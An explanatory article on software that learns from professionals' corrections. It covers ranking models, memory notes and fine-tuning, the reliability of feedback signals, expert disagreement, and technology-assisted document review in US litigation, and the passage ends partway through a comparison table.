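# Machine learning from expert feedback in deployed systems

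## How a tool that learns from its users differs from fixed software

Machine learning from expert feedback is the practice of changing a software tool based on the corrections its professional users make while they work. A correction is anything an expert does that shows an output was wrong or could be better, such as editing it, rejecting it or marking a document as irrelevant. Lawyers use such tools in document review and drafting, and programmers use them in code editors. Most software does not change in response to corrections, such as a lawyer's rejection of a search result.

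Suppose she is searching a client's files for emails about a disputed supply contract. The staff canteen's newsletter, which happens to name the supplier, appears high in the results. She marks it irrelevant.

If a search program is fixed software, its behaviour changes only when its developers release a new version. When a user clicks to dismiss a newsletter from her results, the program may hide it and log the click, but the ranking formula stays the same, so next month's newsletter will rank just as high.

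If the search box runs on a language model, its output depends on the model's weights, the numbers inside a trained model. A large model has billions of them. To train a model, the developer runs examples through it, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. A frozen model is one whose weights stay the same while it is in use. The lawyer can tell a frozen model why the newsletter is irrelevant, and its next answers may well improve because her remark is now part of its input, but the improvement ends with the conversation. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, observe that without a lasting change such adaptation disappears once the feedback is no longer in the model's input. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, describe the same limit from the perspective of a company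 that sells a remedy for it: a system that resolves a hard request today starts from zero when the request comes back tomorrow.

In an updating tool, the click can have a longer-lasting effect. If the system accepts the click as something to learn from, it becomes a lesson. An update is a lasting change that a lesson makes to the tool's behaviour, whether in rules, rankings, notes or weights. After the update, next month's newsletter ranks lower for the lawyer, and perhaps also for colleagues who never saw the first one. A system can collect lessons for weeks before it makes any update from them. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, likewise separates "learning" from the "update" that puts a new version into use.

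### Who changes the tool, and whether anyone can tell

Fixed software and frozen models change when their vendor changes them. A tool that learns from its users also changes because of what they do, often without their intending it, as when the lawyer was only trying to get the newsletter off her screen.

Vendors do make changes, though, and customers do not always hear of them. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) lists new model versions, edited prompt templates and refreshed document collections as things that can alter a product's behaviour while its own code stays the same. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, give that name to changes that materially affect what users get and that the vendor does not disclose. They went through the public documentation of nine model providers and found none that lets an outsider check whether the model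 now answering requests is the one in the published test results. Five of the nine did document a way to request a fixed, dated version, which a buyer would do well to use. A bare product name can point to a moving target: DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" in service while it replaced the model behind it. (One rater did the scoring, from public material only, so some providers may keep better records than they publish.)

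Fixed software ordinarily gives the same output for the same input. A tool that learns from its users may give a different output after an update, since updates are meant to change its answers. A language model often gives different outputs for the same input even when its weights are frozen.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, asked three models which party should win each of 500 US appeals on which the judges had split. They asked each question 20 times, with the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word, set to zero. Claude 3.5 named different winners in different runs on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. The cases were chosen to be hard and the models are now old, but current models also give inconsistent answers, at least outside law. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every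 stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, tested fourteen commercial deployments of current models with 70 requests, each asking whether medical-device documents met some requirement. Each request was sent five times a day on two days. Twelve of the fourteen deployments changed their verdict on at least one request. Through its maker's own service, Claude Opus 5.5 changed its verdict on 11 of the 70 within a single day, and on 23 it cited different passages as evidence.

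The variation comes partly from how computers add. They round as they go, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. A server handles many customers' requests in batches, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order of the additions. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the variation at temperature zero to this. In 1,000 runs of one prompt, the company got 80 different texts. All were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words), then differed on whether Richard Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" or "New York City". When the company forced the additions into a fixed order, all 1,000 texts matched. Suzuki got the same result with an openly available model on his own server. With the fix on, every output was identical to the byte. With it off, under simultaneous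 requests, the text varied on 58 of 70 prompts and the verdict on 5. Many hosted models also ignore or reject the zero setting, so their outputs vary by ordinary chance as well.

This makes it hard to tell whether a tool has learned. If the lawyer corrects an answer and gets a better one the next day, the tool may have updated, the vendor may have changed something, or the answer may have varied by chance. Telling these apart requires repeated runs before and after the correction. The same problem affects reports of unannounced changes. In a small manual study, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) records a database function that passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 and failed one the next day, and suggests that the vendor had changed its infrastructure. That may be right, but run-to-run variation could also explain a single failure.

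A developer can see what changed in fixed software by comparing two versions line by line, though customers usually get only release notes. Whether a person can read a change in a tool that learns from its users depends on where the correction is stored, which the next part covers.

The last difference is how long test results stay valid. A sound test uses a hold-out set, which is a set of cases that the developer keeps out of training and uses only to measure performance, because a tool trained on its test cases can score well on them and be no better at anything else. For a search tool, the usual measures are recall, the share of all relevant items that it found, and precision, the share of the items it selected that are relevant. With fixed software, last month's figures hold as long as the version and the kind of material stay the same. With a frozen language model, they hold as averages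 over many runs, provided the vendor has not changed the system. That condition may not be met even when the model name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. With an updating tool, last month's figures describe an earlier version. The average may have risen since then while a particular task that used to work now fails, which is called a regression.

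### Four places to keep a correction

A ranking model scores every document and sorts by score, and a correction changes the weights used to compute the score. *The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox* (Aberdeen, Pacovsky and Slater) describes how Gmail ranked mail this way, using many hundreds of features, such as how much of a sender's mail the recipient reads.

A written rule has the form "if this, then that", and ordinary program code carries it out: hide everything from the canteen's address.

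Memory consists of text notes stored outside the model. For each new task, the system looks up notes that seem relevant and adds them to the model's input along with the request. This changes the output without changing the model's weights. Some legal drafting assistants already store a lawyer's preferences this way.

Finally, a developer can change the weights of the language model. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new examples, such as drafts that lawyers have corrected. When there is no corrected version to imitate, the developer can turn users' reactions into a reward, a score for each output that training is designed to raise. A coding tool might earn a high reward when the programmer keeps its edit and a low one when she complains. A variant that takes less computation trains an adapter, a small set of added weights, and leaves the original model frozen. The developer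 saves each version of the weights as a checkpoint. Tablan and colleagues note that this approach requires training infrastructure and a new round of evaluation for every update, and that it risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier skills when it trains on new material.

| Where the correction goes | Speed | Reach | Readability | Ease of reversal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
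| Ranking model | Seconds to days | Every document that shares features with the corrected one | Partial: each weight belongs to a known feature, but there may be hundreds | Fair: restore the old weights, or recompute them without the mistaken decision |
| Written rule | At once | Only what matches the rule's condition | Full | Easy: delete or edit the rule |
| Memory | From the next task that calls up the note | Any task for which the system retrieves the note, fitting or not | Full for the note, poor for its effect on a given answer | Easy, unless the system has merged the note into others |
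| Weights of a language model | Hours to months | Potentially every answer to everyone who uses those weights | Almost none | Hard for one lesson: an older checkpoint also loses whatever came after it |

A note learned from one kind of task can affect others, which is easy to miss because each note looks so specific. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes a programming rule that a system learned from one type of repair and then, through a shared store, added to the prompts for unrelated types. In a law firm, a note to "state the weaknesses of our position first" makes sense for internal memos but could turn up in the instructions for a letter to the other side.

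### One correction and two documents

A very small ranking model shows how a correction gets from a document that the lawyer has seen to one that nobody has. The model looks at two features, each 1 if present and 0 if absent: whether the document names the supplier, and whether it is a newsletter. It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results to get a sum *s*, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

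score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

This is the logistic function, and the score estimates the probability that the document is relevant. The weights start at (1, 0), so at first naming the supplier raises a document's score and being a newsletter doesn't affect it. The sum has no bias term (an added constant).

Document A is the canteen newsletter. It has both features, so *s* = 1 + 0 = 1 and the score is 0.73. The lawyer marks it irrelevant, which sets the target at 0. The model then applies the standard rule for learning from one example at a time, which Fox (2014) teaches as stochastic gradient ascent:

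new weight = old weight + learning rate × (target − score) × feature

The learning rate, which sets the size of the step, is 1 here, a large value. The target minus the score is −0.73, and both features are present, so both weights fall by 0.73, to (0.27, −0.73). The sum for A is now −0.46 and its score is 0.39, down from 0.73, so the correction has worked.

Document B is an unreviewed email that names the supplier and is not a newsletter. Like A, it scored 0.73, but with the first weight down to 0.27 its score falls to 0.57, even though it may be what the lawyer is looking for. The formula lowered the weights of both of A's features because one click could not show which was at fault. A rule that hides A would have left B at 0.73, but it would also have left the score of next month's newsletter unchanged.

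That spread to unseen cases is the reason to use a learning tool. The same click lowers the score of a newsletter that does not name the supplier from 0.50 to 0.32, even if the lawyer never opens it. But the same mechanism also lowers B's score, and no setting reliably prevents that while keeping the effect on newsletters. More corrections help, because decisions on other documents gradually show which feature matters. If the lawyer later marks A relevant, this does not fully reverse the first click, because the same formula raises A only to 0.68 and B to 0.71, both below their original 0.73. To remove the click completely, the operator has to restore the old weights or recompute them from a log without it.

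Language models have no such short list of features to inspect, but corrections spread in them too. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) notes that prompts and stored skills can help the tasks that supplied the feedback but disrupt behaviour elsewhere. Li and colleagues give the example of a user who corrects a fact in an explanation and asks for an analogy from the kitchen. Any good answer needs the right fact, but the analogy suits only that request, and a system that made it a default would use it where nobody wants it.

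### When the tool learns, and for whom

A tool can learn during use, updating after each correction or small batch, or its operator can collect feedback and retrain it periodically. In *Learning as emails arrive*, Winn argues for learning during use with the example of a program that predicts which emails a person will reply to. The program has to learn from each new email once the user has answered it or plainly will not, rather than train only once. Language models have mostly been retrained periodically. Cursor, which makes a code editor, describes its practice of releasing new models throughout the day as unusual and says that most other providers release one every few months. The two approaches have moved closer together, since Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they retrain a Cursor model as often as every five hours. The main practical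 difference is the delay between feedback and update. Periodic retraining leaves time to test the new version on a hold-out set and reject it if it fails, whereas the operator of a tool that updates on every click must rely on limits set beforehand and checks made afterwards.

Designers also choose whether a correction affects one user or everyone. Priority Inbox did both. It scored email with the logistic formula above, in which the sum combined global weights shared by all users with personal weights that recorded only how a user differed from the rest. Each email adjusted the personal weights more than the global ones, and a manual correction counted for more than an inference from what the user opened. Aberdeen and colleagues tested the system on 160,000 emails that users had marked by hand. The global weights alone got 45% wrong. Adding personal weights cut that to 38%, and adding a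 personal cut-off for importance cut it to 31%. These error rates are higher than in everyday use, where Aberdeen and colleagues put accuracy at about 80%, because users mostly mark mail that the program has already got wrong. Personal weights help this much because people disagree about which mail is important. Where experts should agree, as on whether a court has overruled a precedent, correcting the tool for only one user leaves everyone else with the error.

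## Deciding which corrections to learn from

Users often accept or change a tool's output without carefully judging its quality. A lawyer may accept a bad draft because she is in a hurry, or strike out a sound sentence because she dislikes its rhythm. A system that learns from every such act will repeat her oversights, and if it updates a model that the whole firm shares, they will appear in her colleagues' drafts too. The designer therefore has to decide which corrections the system should learn from, and that depends partly on the kind of signal.

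### What the signals show and hide

An explicit rating, such as a thumbs-up or a star score, is a user's deliberate judgment of the output. It doesn't show what the user liked or disliked, and many users never leave one. Ratings also aren't always the most useful signal. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) cites a 2018 machine translation experiment in which Kreutzer and colleagues got more use out of signals inferred from users' behaviour than out of star ratings.

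An edit carries more information because the edited text is an example of what the user wanted. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a learning system for Tencent's code-completion tool that uses this idea. When the tool suggests code, the system records the text just before and after the gap where the code would go. It waits until the programmer has moved to another file or changed that surrounding text, then treats whatever now fills the gap as the right answer, whether she accepted the suggestion, changed it or typed something else. A language model trims this to the part she needed at that moment. Further checks discard code that contains syntax errors, passwords or personal data. Over five months, the share of suggestions that Tencent's programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. These are the company's own figures, and they measure acceptance rather than code quality.

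An edit does not show why the expert made it. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the final code may be a quick workaround rather than the best solution. A lawyer may likewise edit a contract to make a concession to the other side that she would never want in the next one. She may also not have read the text she left unchanged.

Accepting an output shows that the user let it pass, but not how closely she checked it. Rejection is usually more deliberate, but a lawyer may reject a clause because it is wrong or because the client has changed its mind, and the system records the same click in both cases. If she asks for the same thing again, the first answer probably failed, although she may only want a second version to compare.

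Silence is the hardest feedback to interpret. In Kongsilp's experiments, a program simulated the users and stayed silent 20% of the time regardless of the result, so its silence carried no information about the result. Real users may be silent more often after good results, or after bad ones, but the operator would have to measure that for each tool. Even moving straight on to the next request is ambiguous. Kongsilp first treated it as mild approval and later as no verdict.

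Later outcomes can reveal problems nobody noticed at the time, such as when a customer returns a pair of shoes or a court refuses a filing because a required statement is missing. But outcomes arrive late and have many causes. A sound brief can still lose, and Dong and colleagues expect it to be hard to tell which suggestion contributed to the result when a task runs over days or weeks.

### Results that get no feedback

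A lawyer reviewing search results can only correct the ones she reads. If an important email is ranked 900th and she stops at the 50th, she will never mark it relevant. A system that treats the missing mark as a sign of irrelevance may then rank the email even lower. This is selection bias, because the tool's ranking determines which documents get feedback.

Users are poor judges of how much they have missed. Cormack and Grossman's *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall* cites an older study by Blair and Maron, in which users stopped searching when they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents but had actually found 20%. Researchers' test collections have a related weakness, because people usually judge only a pool of likely documents and everything outside it is counted as not relevant. A working tool should record unseen documents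 as unknown and show the user a few picked at random from far down the list.

Among the results that do appear, position matters. People look at the top of a list more often than at the bottom, so the first result collects clicks partly for being first. A common model of this multiplies two probabilities:

chance of a click = chance that the user looks at that position × chance that she clicks once she has looked

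Suppose users always look at the first search result and look at the fifth 20% of the time. If half of the users who look at the first document open it, it gets 50 clicks in 100 searches. If 80% of those who look at the fifth document open it, it gets only 100 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 16 clicks, even though it is the better document. Dividing each count by the chance that a user looks at that position gives 50 and 80, which ranks the two correctly. Statisticians call this method inverse propensity weighting.

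To find out how often people look at each position, the operator can swap results at random in a small share of searches. If the same documents get 20% as many clicks in fifth place as in first, people look at fifth place 20% as often. The correction assumes that looking depends only on position, though a striking title can attract attention anywhere on the page. Where the chance of looking is 1%, a single stray click counts as 100. The correction also can't help a document that nobody saw, because it has no clicks to weight.

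A cruder method avoids estimating these chances. If the lawyer passes over the first two results and opens the third, the system records that she preferred the third to the other two, but not whether any of them was good. Kongsilp cites a 2002 paper by Joachims on search engines for treating clicks as relative preferences.

In legal document review, the lawyer must decide on every document, so she can't skip the lower-ranked ones. Cormack and Grossman note that reviewers' decisions still depend on the order in which documents arrive and on how many of them are relevant. Some studies suggest that people who see a high proportion of relevant documents become less likely to mark one relevant, which may be because they tire or because they get better at telling relevant documents from irrelevant ones.

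### How many lessons are faulty

Suppose a drafting tool writes 100 drafts and 20 are defective. A lawyer catches 12 of the defective drafts and accepts the other 88 drafts, 8 of which are defective. If the tool learns from every accepted draft, 9% of the examples it learns from are defective. If she catches only 6, she accepts 94 drafts, and 14 of them (15%) are defective.

In general, if a share *d* of drafts is defective and the reviewer catches a share *c* of those, then

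faulty share of lessons = d(1 − c) / (1 − dc)

This assumes that she never rejects a sound draft. Her review helps, since without it 20% of the lessons would be faulty. But a better tool does not guarantee cleaner lessons. If the defect rate halves to 10% and she still catches 60% of defects, the faulty share falls from 9% to about 4%. If she has come to trust the tool and now catches only 30%, the share is about 7%, and most of the improvement is lost.

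Her corrected versions of the 12 drafts she caught can also serve as lessons. That makes 100 lessons, 8 of them faulty, provided she fixed everything that was wrong in the 12. The system cannot identify those 8, and they are likely to contain the kind of defect she has trouble noticing. A second lawyer can at least estimate the number of faulty lessons by checking a random sample of the 88 accepted drafts. If the second lawyer misses nothing, she should expect to find four or five defective drafts in a sample of 50.

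How much damage a 9% fault rate does depends on how the tool learns. Cormack and Grossman simulated a ranking model that learned from one of two reviewers on the same search topic. Judged against the official answers, the first reviewer would have found 34% of the relevant documents in a full manual review, and the second 59%. The model brought relevant documents to the top about equally fast whichever reviewer it learned from. They conclude that such a system need not amplify its users' errors. A ranking model like this learns from many decisions, so sound ones can outweigh a wrong one, but a language model that trains on a handful of examples has much less protection against errors.

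### Training every night on users' reactions

Kongsilp's study compares ways of choosing which attempts a language model learns from over many successive updates. Kongsilp froze small models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, and gave each an adapter to train. Each day the model attempted 30 tasks, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. A judge then chose which attempts to train the adapter on overnight. At regular intervals, the model was tested on held-out tasks. The study comprises 127 such runs, the longest lasting a year.

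Most of the runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop in which the model has to find and buy what the user asks for. The smaller model scored about 13 out of 100 there before any learning. The table gives average scores, usually over five runs.

| What chose the lessons | Day 14 | Later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The true outcome, which no deployed system has | 63 | 61 after a year (one run) |
| The user's stated verdict, read without error | 42 | |
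| The model's own review of its work | 27 | |
| The same, with the user's words added | 23 | 5 after a year (separate runs) |
| Reaction reader, version 1, with plain-spoken users | 40 | |
| Reaction reader, version 2, with realistic users | 23 | |
| Reaction reader, version 3, with realistic users | 45 | 15 on day 60 |
| Nothing: no learning | 14 | |

When the model reviewed its own work, it learned quickly and then lost most of what it had gained. The average score across those runs was 55 on day 7 and 27 on day 14. Giving the model the user's words as well did not help. In the year-long runs with this setup, the average peaked at 52 around day 6, was back near its starting level by day 14 and never recovered. Scores fell with all four adapter designs Kongsilp tried, including some meant to protect earlier learning.

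The reaction reader is a second small model that reads only the user's request and what she did or wrote next. It never receives the work itself and it stays frozen, so the learning model can't influence it. Version 1 had users who said plainly whether the purchase was right. It accepted at most seven lessons per run in 14 days, and four of the five runs still reached 34 or more.

Version 2 faced users who behave more like people, some of whom give up politely. In one case, the user wanted men's loafers in size 6.5, and the model bought nothing. The user thanked it warmly for trying and left. Version 2 gave this failed attempt the top score, and the model learned from it. Three of the five runs learned from one to three such cases each on the first night. By the next day their scores had fallen to between 0 and 3, and they stayed there. The other two runs reached 55 and 57.

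Kongsilp then split the reader's task into two steps. Version 3 first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and scores it only if it is. On recorded reactions, it misclassified 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as successes, compared with 15.8% for version 2. But it also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% compared with 70%. Four of the five runs were between 53 and 60 on day 14, and the fifth collapsed after learning from a single give-up.

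The four good runs then fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although no more than 10% of their lessons were faulty. They were getting about two lessons a day, while the runs that used the true outcome got about 20. Kongsilp leaves the cause open. The scarcity of lessons is the obvious explanation, but the version 1 runs had even fewer and held their gains for 14 days. A run with the true outcome as judge and only two lessons a day would help settle the question, but Kongsilp has not yet done one.

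The last experiment used customer service conversations, in which the model changes bookings and orders in a database that the customer cannot see. Customers often thanked it sincerely after it had failed. One asked it to cancel all upcoming flights and ended the conversation by saying that everything was perfect, although the model had not done so. Version 3 interpreted the thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted as lessons were failures. Over 30 days, the share of test tasks that the larger model solved fell from 23% to 4%. Similarly, clients who thank their lawyer for a contract usually can't tell if a clause is missing.

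Correct lessons did not fully protect the model either. Even when the true outcome was used to judge the lessons, the larger model's score fell from 23% to 13%. It practised airline and retail tasks, and nearly three quarters of its lessons came from the airline tasks, where it succeeded more often. Its airline score rose from 28% to 35%, but its score on telecom tasks, which it never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. The tests were small and each condition had only three runs, so the result is a reason for caution but not firm evidence.

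Across 97 of the 14-day shop runs, the share of failed attempts among the lessons had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the final score (−1 would mean that runs with a higher share of failures always ended lower). Kongsilp calls this partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed can produce only failures to learn from. Without the runs that used the true outcome, the correlation is −0.61. The first night gives a cleaner comparison, since all runs start from about the same level. Of the 20 shop runs with a reaction reader, seven learned from a failed attempt that night. Six of those seven ended at 3 or below, compared with none of the other 13.

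A law firm should not expect these numbers to carry over. All the users were simulated, and Kongsilp designed the ones in the shop. Version 3 did better in the shop partly because its labelling guide contained an example almost identical to the give-up that had defeated version 2. The models are tiny by current standards, and larger ones may review their own work better. The models also mainly learned to complete purchases, which is a simple thing to learn. The model completed a purchase in 19% of test tasks before training and in 99% after two weeks with the true outcome as judge, but the quality of its purchases hardly changed. A "collapse" meant that it stopped buying. The study has a single author, who is affiliated with the company that funded it.

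Even so, the customer-service result would hold however well a system interpreted thanks, because it can't learn from them what the customer didn't know. Kongsilp advises trusting a verdict only where the user could check the result, learning nothing from unclear reactions, and adding outcomes that someone has verified.

### When experts disagree

A program could compute whether the purchase in the simulated shop was right, but the relevance of a document can often be judged only by asking people, whose opinions differ. Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, studied how such differences affect TREC, a series of public tests of search systems run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For each topic, NIST had judgments from a primary assessor and two others, with 14 people taking part in all. The three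 often disagreed, but the ranking of the competing search systems hardly changed when Voorhees used a different set of judgments.

*Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) repeats such agreement studies on a newer test collection. The two assessors agreed on only about 15% of the documents that at least one of them had marked relevant, yet the rankings still correlated at about 0.9.

This is reassuring for someone choosing between two versions of a tool, because the same version will probably win whichever of two competent lawyers supplies the test judgments. It is less helpful for assessing a claim that a tool finds 90% of the relevant documents, since that figure can depend on who decides what is relevant. Voorhees took 65% recall at 65% precision as a practical ceiling for search systems, on the grounds that people agree with one another only to about that level.

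Cormack and Grossman doubted that ceiling and tested it with the help of Roger Christman, Virginia's senior state records archivist. Christman had reviewed 401,960 emails from former governor Tim Kaine's administration for his job. He had decided which emails fell under a legal hold (an order to preserve evidence) concerning the Virginia Tech shooting, which of the rest were archival records, and which of those the state had to restrict. More than two years later, he reviewed a sample of 2,798 again without seeing his earlier answers. Two months after that, he reviewed the 901 on which his first two answers differed, again without seeing those answers.

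Of the documents he marked positive in at least one review, the share he marked positive in both (the overlap) was 80.6% for the legal hold, 60.2% for archival records and 64.2% for restricted ones. In both reviews, he was applying his own criteria to the same emails. When he answered a third time, he sometimes agreed with his first review and sometimes with his second, leaning towards "no", and he remarked that "this was a challenging review".

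Cormack and Grossman then simulated a review in which a ranking model learned from Christman's original decisions as the review proceeded. Where the model's prediction differed from his original decision, they used his second decision. They scored the result against a final standard that used his third decision wherever the first two differed.

| Average over three questions | Recall | Precision | Emails to review |
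| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Christman's original review | 95% | 83% | 310,196 |
| Model, with a second opinion on conflicts | 93% | 88% | 136,993 |

The difference in recall is within the range expected by chance, but the gain in precision is not. The text says that no difference exceeds 0.5%, but the table shows a difference of five percentage points in precision. The amount of work saved varied widely. Christman would have had to review about a tenth as many emails for the legal hold, but 87% as many for archival records. Because his second review both settled the conflicts and helped define the right answer, the comparison may overstate the model's performance.

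Another simulation in the same paper, run on 49 TREC topics, avoids that problem by using three different people. One reviews documents, another settles conflicts between the reviewer and the model, and a third supplies the official answers. The reviewers alone would have averaged 57% recall and 69% precision if they had read all 567,528 documents. With the model and a second opinion, they averaged 64% recall and 82% precision after reading about 23,700. So a tool can do better than the person who trains it, at least when someone else checks the documents they classify differently.

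### Error, judgment and style

People can disagree widely about questions that have a definite answer. Grossman and Cormack (2012), in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, asked eleven experts in legal document review to judge, without a ruler, which of 25 drawings of the letter T were taller than they were wide. Height and width differed by more than 5% in every drawing, so a ruler would have given the correct answer each time. The experts gave nine different sets of answers, and their accuracy ranged from 48% to 96%.

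Grossman and Cormack then asked how much of the disagreement in real review is of this kind. At TREC in 2009, law students and contract attorneys had reviewed about 49,000 documents for seven requests for documents in mock litigation, following written guidelines. The competing teams appealed 2,976 of those decisions, and a senior lawyer for each request overturned 89% of them. Grossman and Cormack re-read a sample of the overturned decisions, expecting to find mostly borderline cases. In their view, the senior lawyer was clearly right in nearly 90% and clearly wrong in about 5%, and only about 5% were open to argument. A typical error was to mark an email that used the phrase "rip it to shreds" as evidence of document destruction. One arguable case concerned deleting spare copies of a list, which may or may not count as destruction.

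These proportions apply to decisions that someone had already challenged and overturned, and both authors had taken part in the 2009 exercise. Christman's remark about his third review suggests instead that the documents were hard to classify. The two findings can both be true, because hurried first reviews by junior staff contain many simple mistakes, while the errors that remain after an expert's review more often involve difficult documents.

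Some differences in judgment are not caused by mistakes. In *A Comparison of Primary and Secondary Relevance Judgements for Real-Life Topics*, Wakeling, Halvey and colleagues start from what they describe as the generally accepted view in search research that relevance is subjective and depends on a person's context. For example, a lawyer running a case may want an email because of a theory she has not yet shared with anyone. A colleague who marks it irrelevant has not made an error, given what he knows.

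A system should not learn from a correction if the expert made it by mistake. Finding these mistakes requires a second judgment, either from a colleague or from the same expert without her first answer in view. Getting a second judgment on every document, and a third where the first two differ, would add 1,100 decisions for 1,000 documents with 10% disagreement. Checking only the documents where the tool and the expert disagree adds far fewer. In Cormack and Grossman's 49-topic simulation, it added about 750 decisions per topic to nearly 23,000.

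When informed people would still disagree after a careful look, neither answer should be discarded as an error. If the work needs a single standard, as a document production in one lawsuit does, the system should refer the question to a senior reviewer and learn from the ruling. The reviewer should record the reason for it, because senior reviewers change their minds too. Grossman, who had been the senior lawyer for one of the 2009 topics, looked again at ten of her own disputed decisions, reversed three, and called two more arguable. If no senior reviewer is available, Cormack and Grossman suggest treating the document as relevant if missing a relevant document would be worse than including an irrelevant one, and as not relevant if the reverse is true.

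A change of style, such as "before" for "prior to", should apply only to the drafts of the lawyer who made it, unless the firm adopts it. The pattern of corrections often shows which changes are stylistic. An edit that a lawyer makes for every client is probably her own taste, while one she makes for a single client probably reflects what that client wants. If many lawyers independently make the same edit, the tool is probably at fault. When the pattern is unclear, the system can ask whether the change should apply to this document, to all her documents or to everyone's. It should ask only about edits that recur or would affect other people, because a lawyer who has to explain every edit will stop answering.

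Rarity alone is a bad reason to discard a correction. Dong and colleagues give less weight to edits to which their model assigns very low probability, such as large pasted blocks, so that it does not learn one programmer's quirks. This is sensible for a code completion system with over 10,000 users a day. In a law firm, an improbable edit may come from the only partner who has read that morning's court judgment, so the system should send it to a second reviewer.

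## Learning within one case: document review in litigation

Document review in lawsuits is the best-tested use of software that learns from lawyers' decisions. In a US civil case, each side can send the other a written request for documents. The recipient, called the producing party, searches its own files for them, holds back privileged material such as letters to and from its lawyers, and hands over the rest. The federal rules require a reasonable search proportionate to the stakes, not a perfect one, and a lawyer must sign to certify that the response meets that standard. The producing party might prefer to keep a damaging email hidden, so the requesting party usually wants evidence that the search was sound.

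Reading every document is expensive. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which 322,524 documents cost $791,700 to process and review, and a 2012 RAND survey that put review at 73% of the cost of producing electronic documents. (Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which sells review software.) Keyword searches reduce the reading but can miss many relevant documents. In Blair and Maron's study, lawyers and paralegals searching by keyword found 20% of the relevant documents.

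### From Rocchio's formula to continuous active learning

Relevance feedback means improving a search with the user's verdicts on its first results. Joseph Rocchio gave it its classic form in the 1960s, in work on an experimental search system called SMART. The system represents the query and every document as a list of numbers, one for each word. To score a document, it multiplies the document's numbers by the query's and adds the results. Once the user has marked some results, it computes a new query:

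new query = α × old query + β × (average of the relevant documents) − γ × (average of the irrelevant documents)

The three constants set how much each part counts. Common values are 1, 0.75 and 0.15, which give relevant examples more influence than irrelevant ones.

Suppose the lawyer in the supply dispute searches for the supplier's name. She marks as relevant an email containing the name and the word "penalty", and marks as irrelevant the canteen newsletter, which contains the name and the word "lunch". If each word counts as 1 when present, the new query gives the name a weight of 1 + 0.75 − 0.15 = 1.6, "penalty" 0.75 and "lunch" −0.15. An email that contains "penalty" but not the supplier's name scored 0 before and now scores 0.75, so the search can find documents that her original search term missed.

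Continuous active learning repeats this loop until the review is over, and replaces the averages with a trained ranking model, or classifier. Cormack and Grossman (2015), in *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, describe a version called AutoTAR that needs no tuning for the individual case:

1. The lawyer supplies one relevant document, the seed. She can find it with an ordinary search or write it herself from the wording of the request.
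2. The program picks 100 unreviewed documents at random and temporarily labels them "not relevant".
3. It trains a classifier on the seed, the lawyer's decisions so far and the 100 temporary examples.
4. It drops the temporary labels and shows her the highest-scoring unreviewed documents. The first batch is a single document.
5. She marks each one relevant or not relevant, and her decisions join the training examples.
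6. The program enlarges the batch by a tenth, rounded up, and goes back to step 2.
7. The loop ends when she decides that she has found enough.

At the start, the only example is a relevant one, and the temporary labels give the classifier something to contrast it with. If 1% of the collection is relevant, about one of the 100 labels will be wrong. The program picks a new 100 every round, so a wrong label does not last.

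The batches start small so that the classifier can improve after every early decision. They grow by one document a round at first, so the lawyer has reviewed 55 documents after ten rounds. Once they reach 11 documents, they grow faster. If the batch stayed at one, the program would have to rescore the whole collection after every decision, which takes too long with hundreds of thousands of documents.

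The choice of seed made little difference to AutoTAR. On four TREC topics, it reached 75% recall after the reviewer read between 2,200 and 8,300 documents, whether the seed was a top search result, a random relevant document or the text of the request. An earlier version, which started from 1,000 keyword hits and used batches of 1,000, required reading between 3,400 and 9,400. In wider tests, AutoTAR sometimes found almost nothing beyond the seed, generally on topics with few relevant documents. A lawyer would notice this early and could start again with a different seed.

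### Likely, doubtful or random documents

Continuous active learning shows the lawyer the documents most likely to be relevant. This may seem a poor way to train a classifier, since she will often just confirm its predictions. *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2014) compared it with two other methods then in commercial use. In simple active learning, the lawyer marks the documents about which the classifier is least certain. In simple passive learning, she usually marks a random sample. With both methods, training eventually stops, and she then reviews the documents the classifier selects.

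The comparison used eight review tasks, four from TREC and four from real legal matters. The collections held between about 290,000 and 1.1 million documents, of which 0.25% to 3.9% were relevant. A program stood in for the reviewer by looking up the decision a person had made on each document in an earlier review, mistakes included. Cormack and Grossman scored the results against a separate, more carefully prepared standard. The table gives the number of documents, in thousands, the reviewer had to read to reach 75% recall, including those used for training. "Best" is the training size that turned out to need the least reading.

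| Task | Likeliest documents (continuous) | Doubtful documents, 5,000 for training | Doubtful, best size | Random documents, 5,000 for training | Random, best size |
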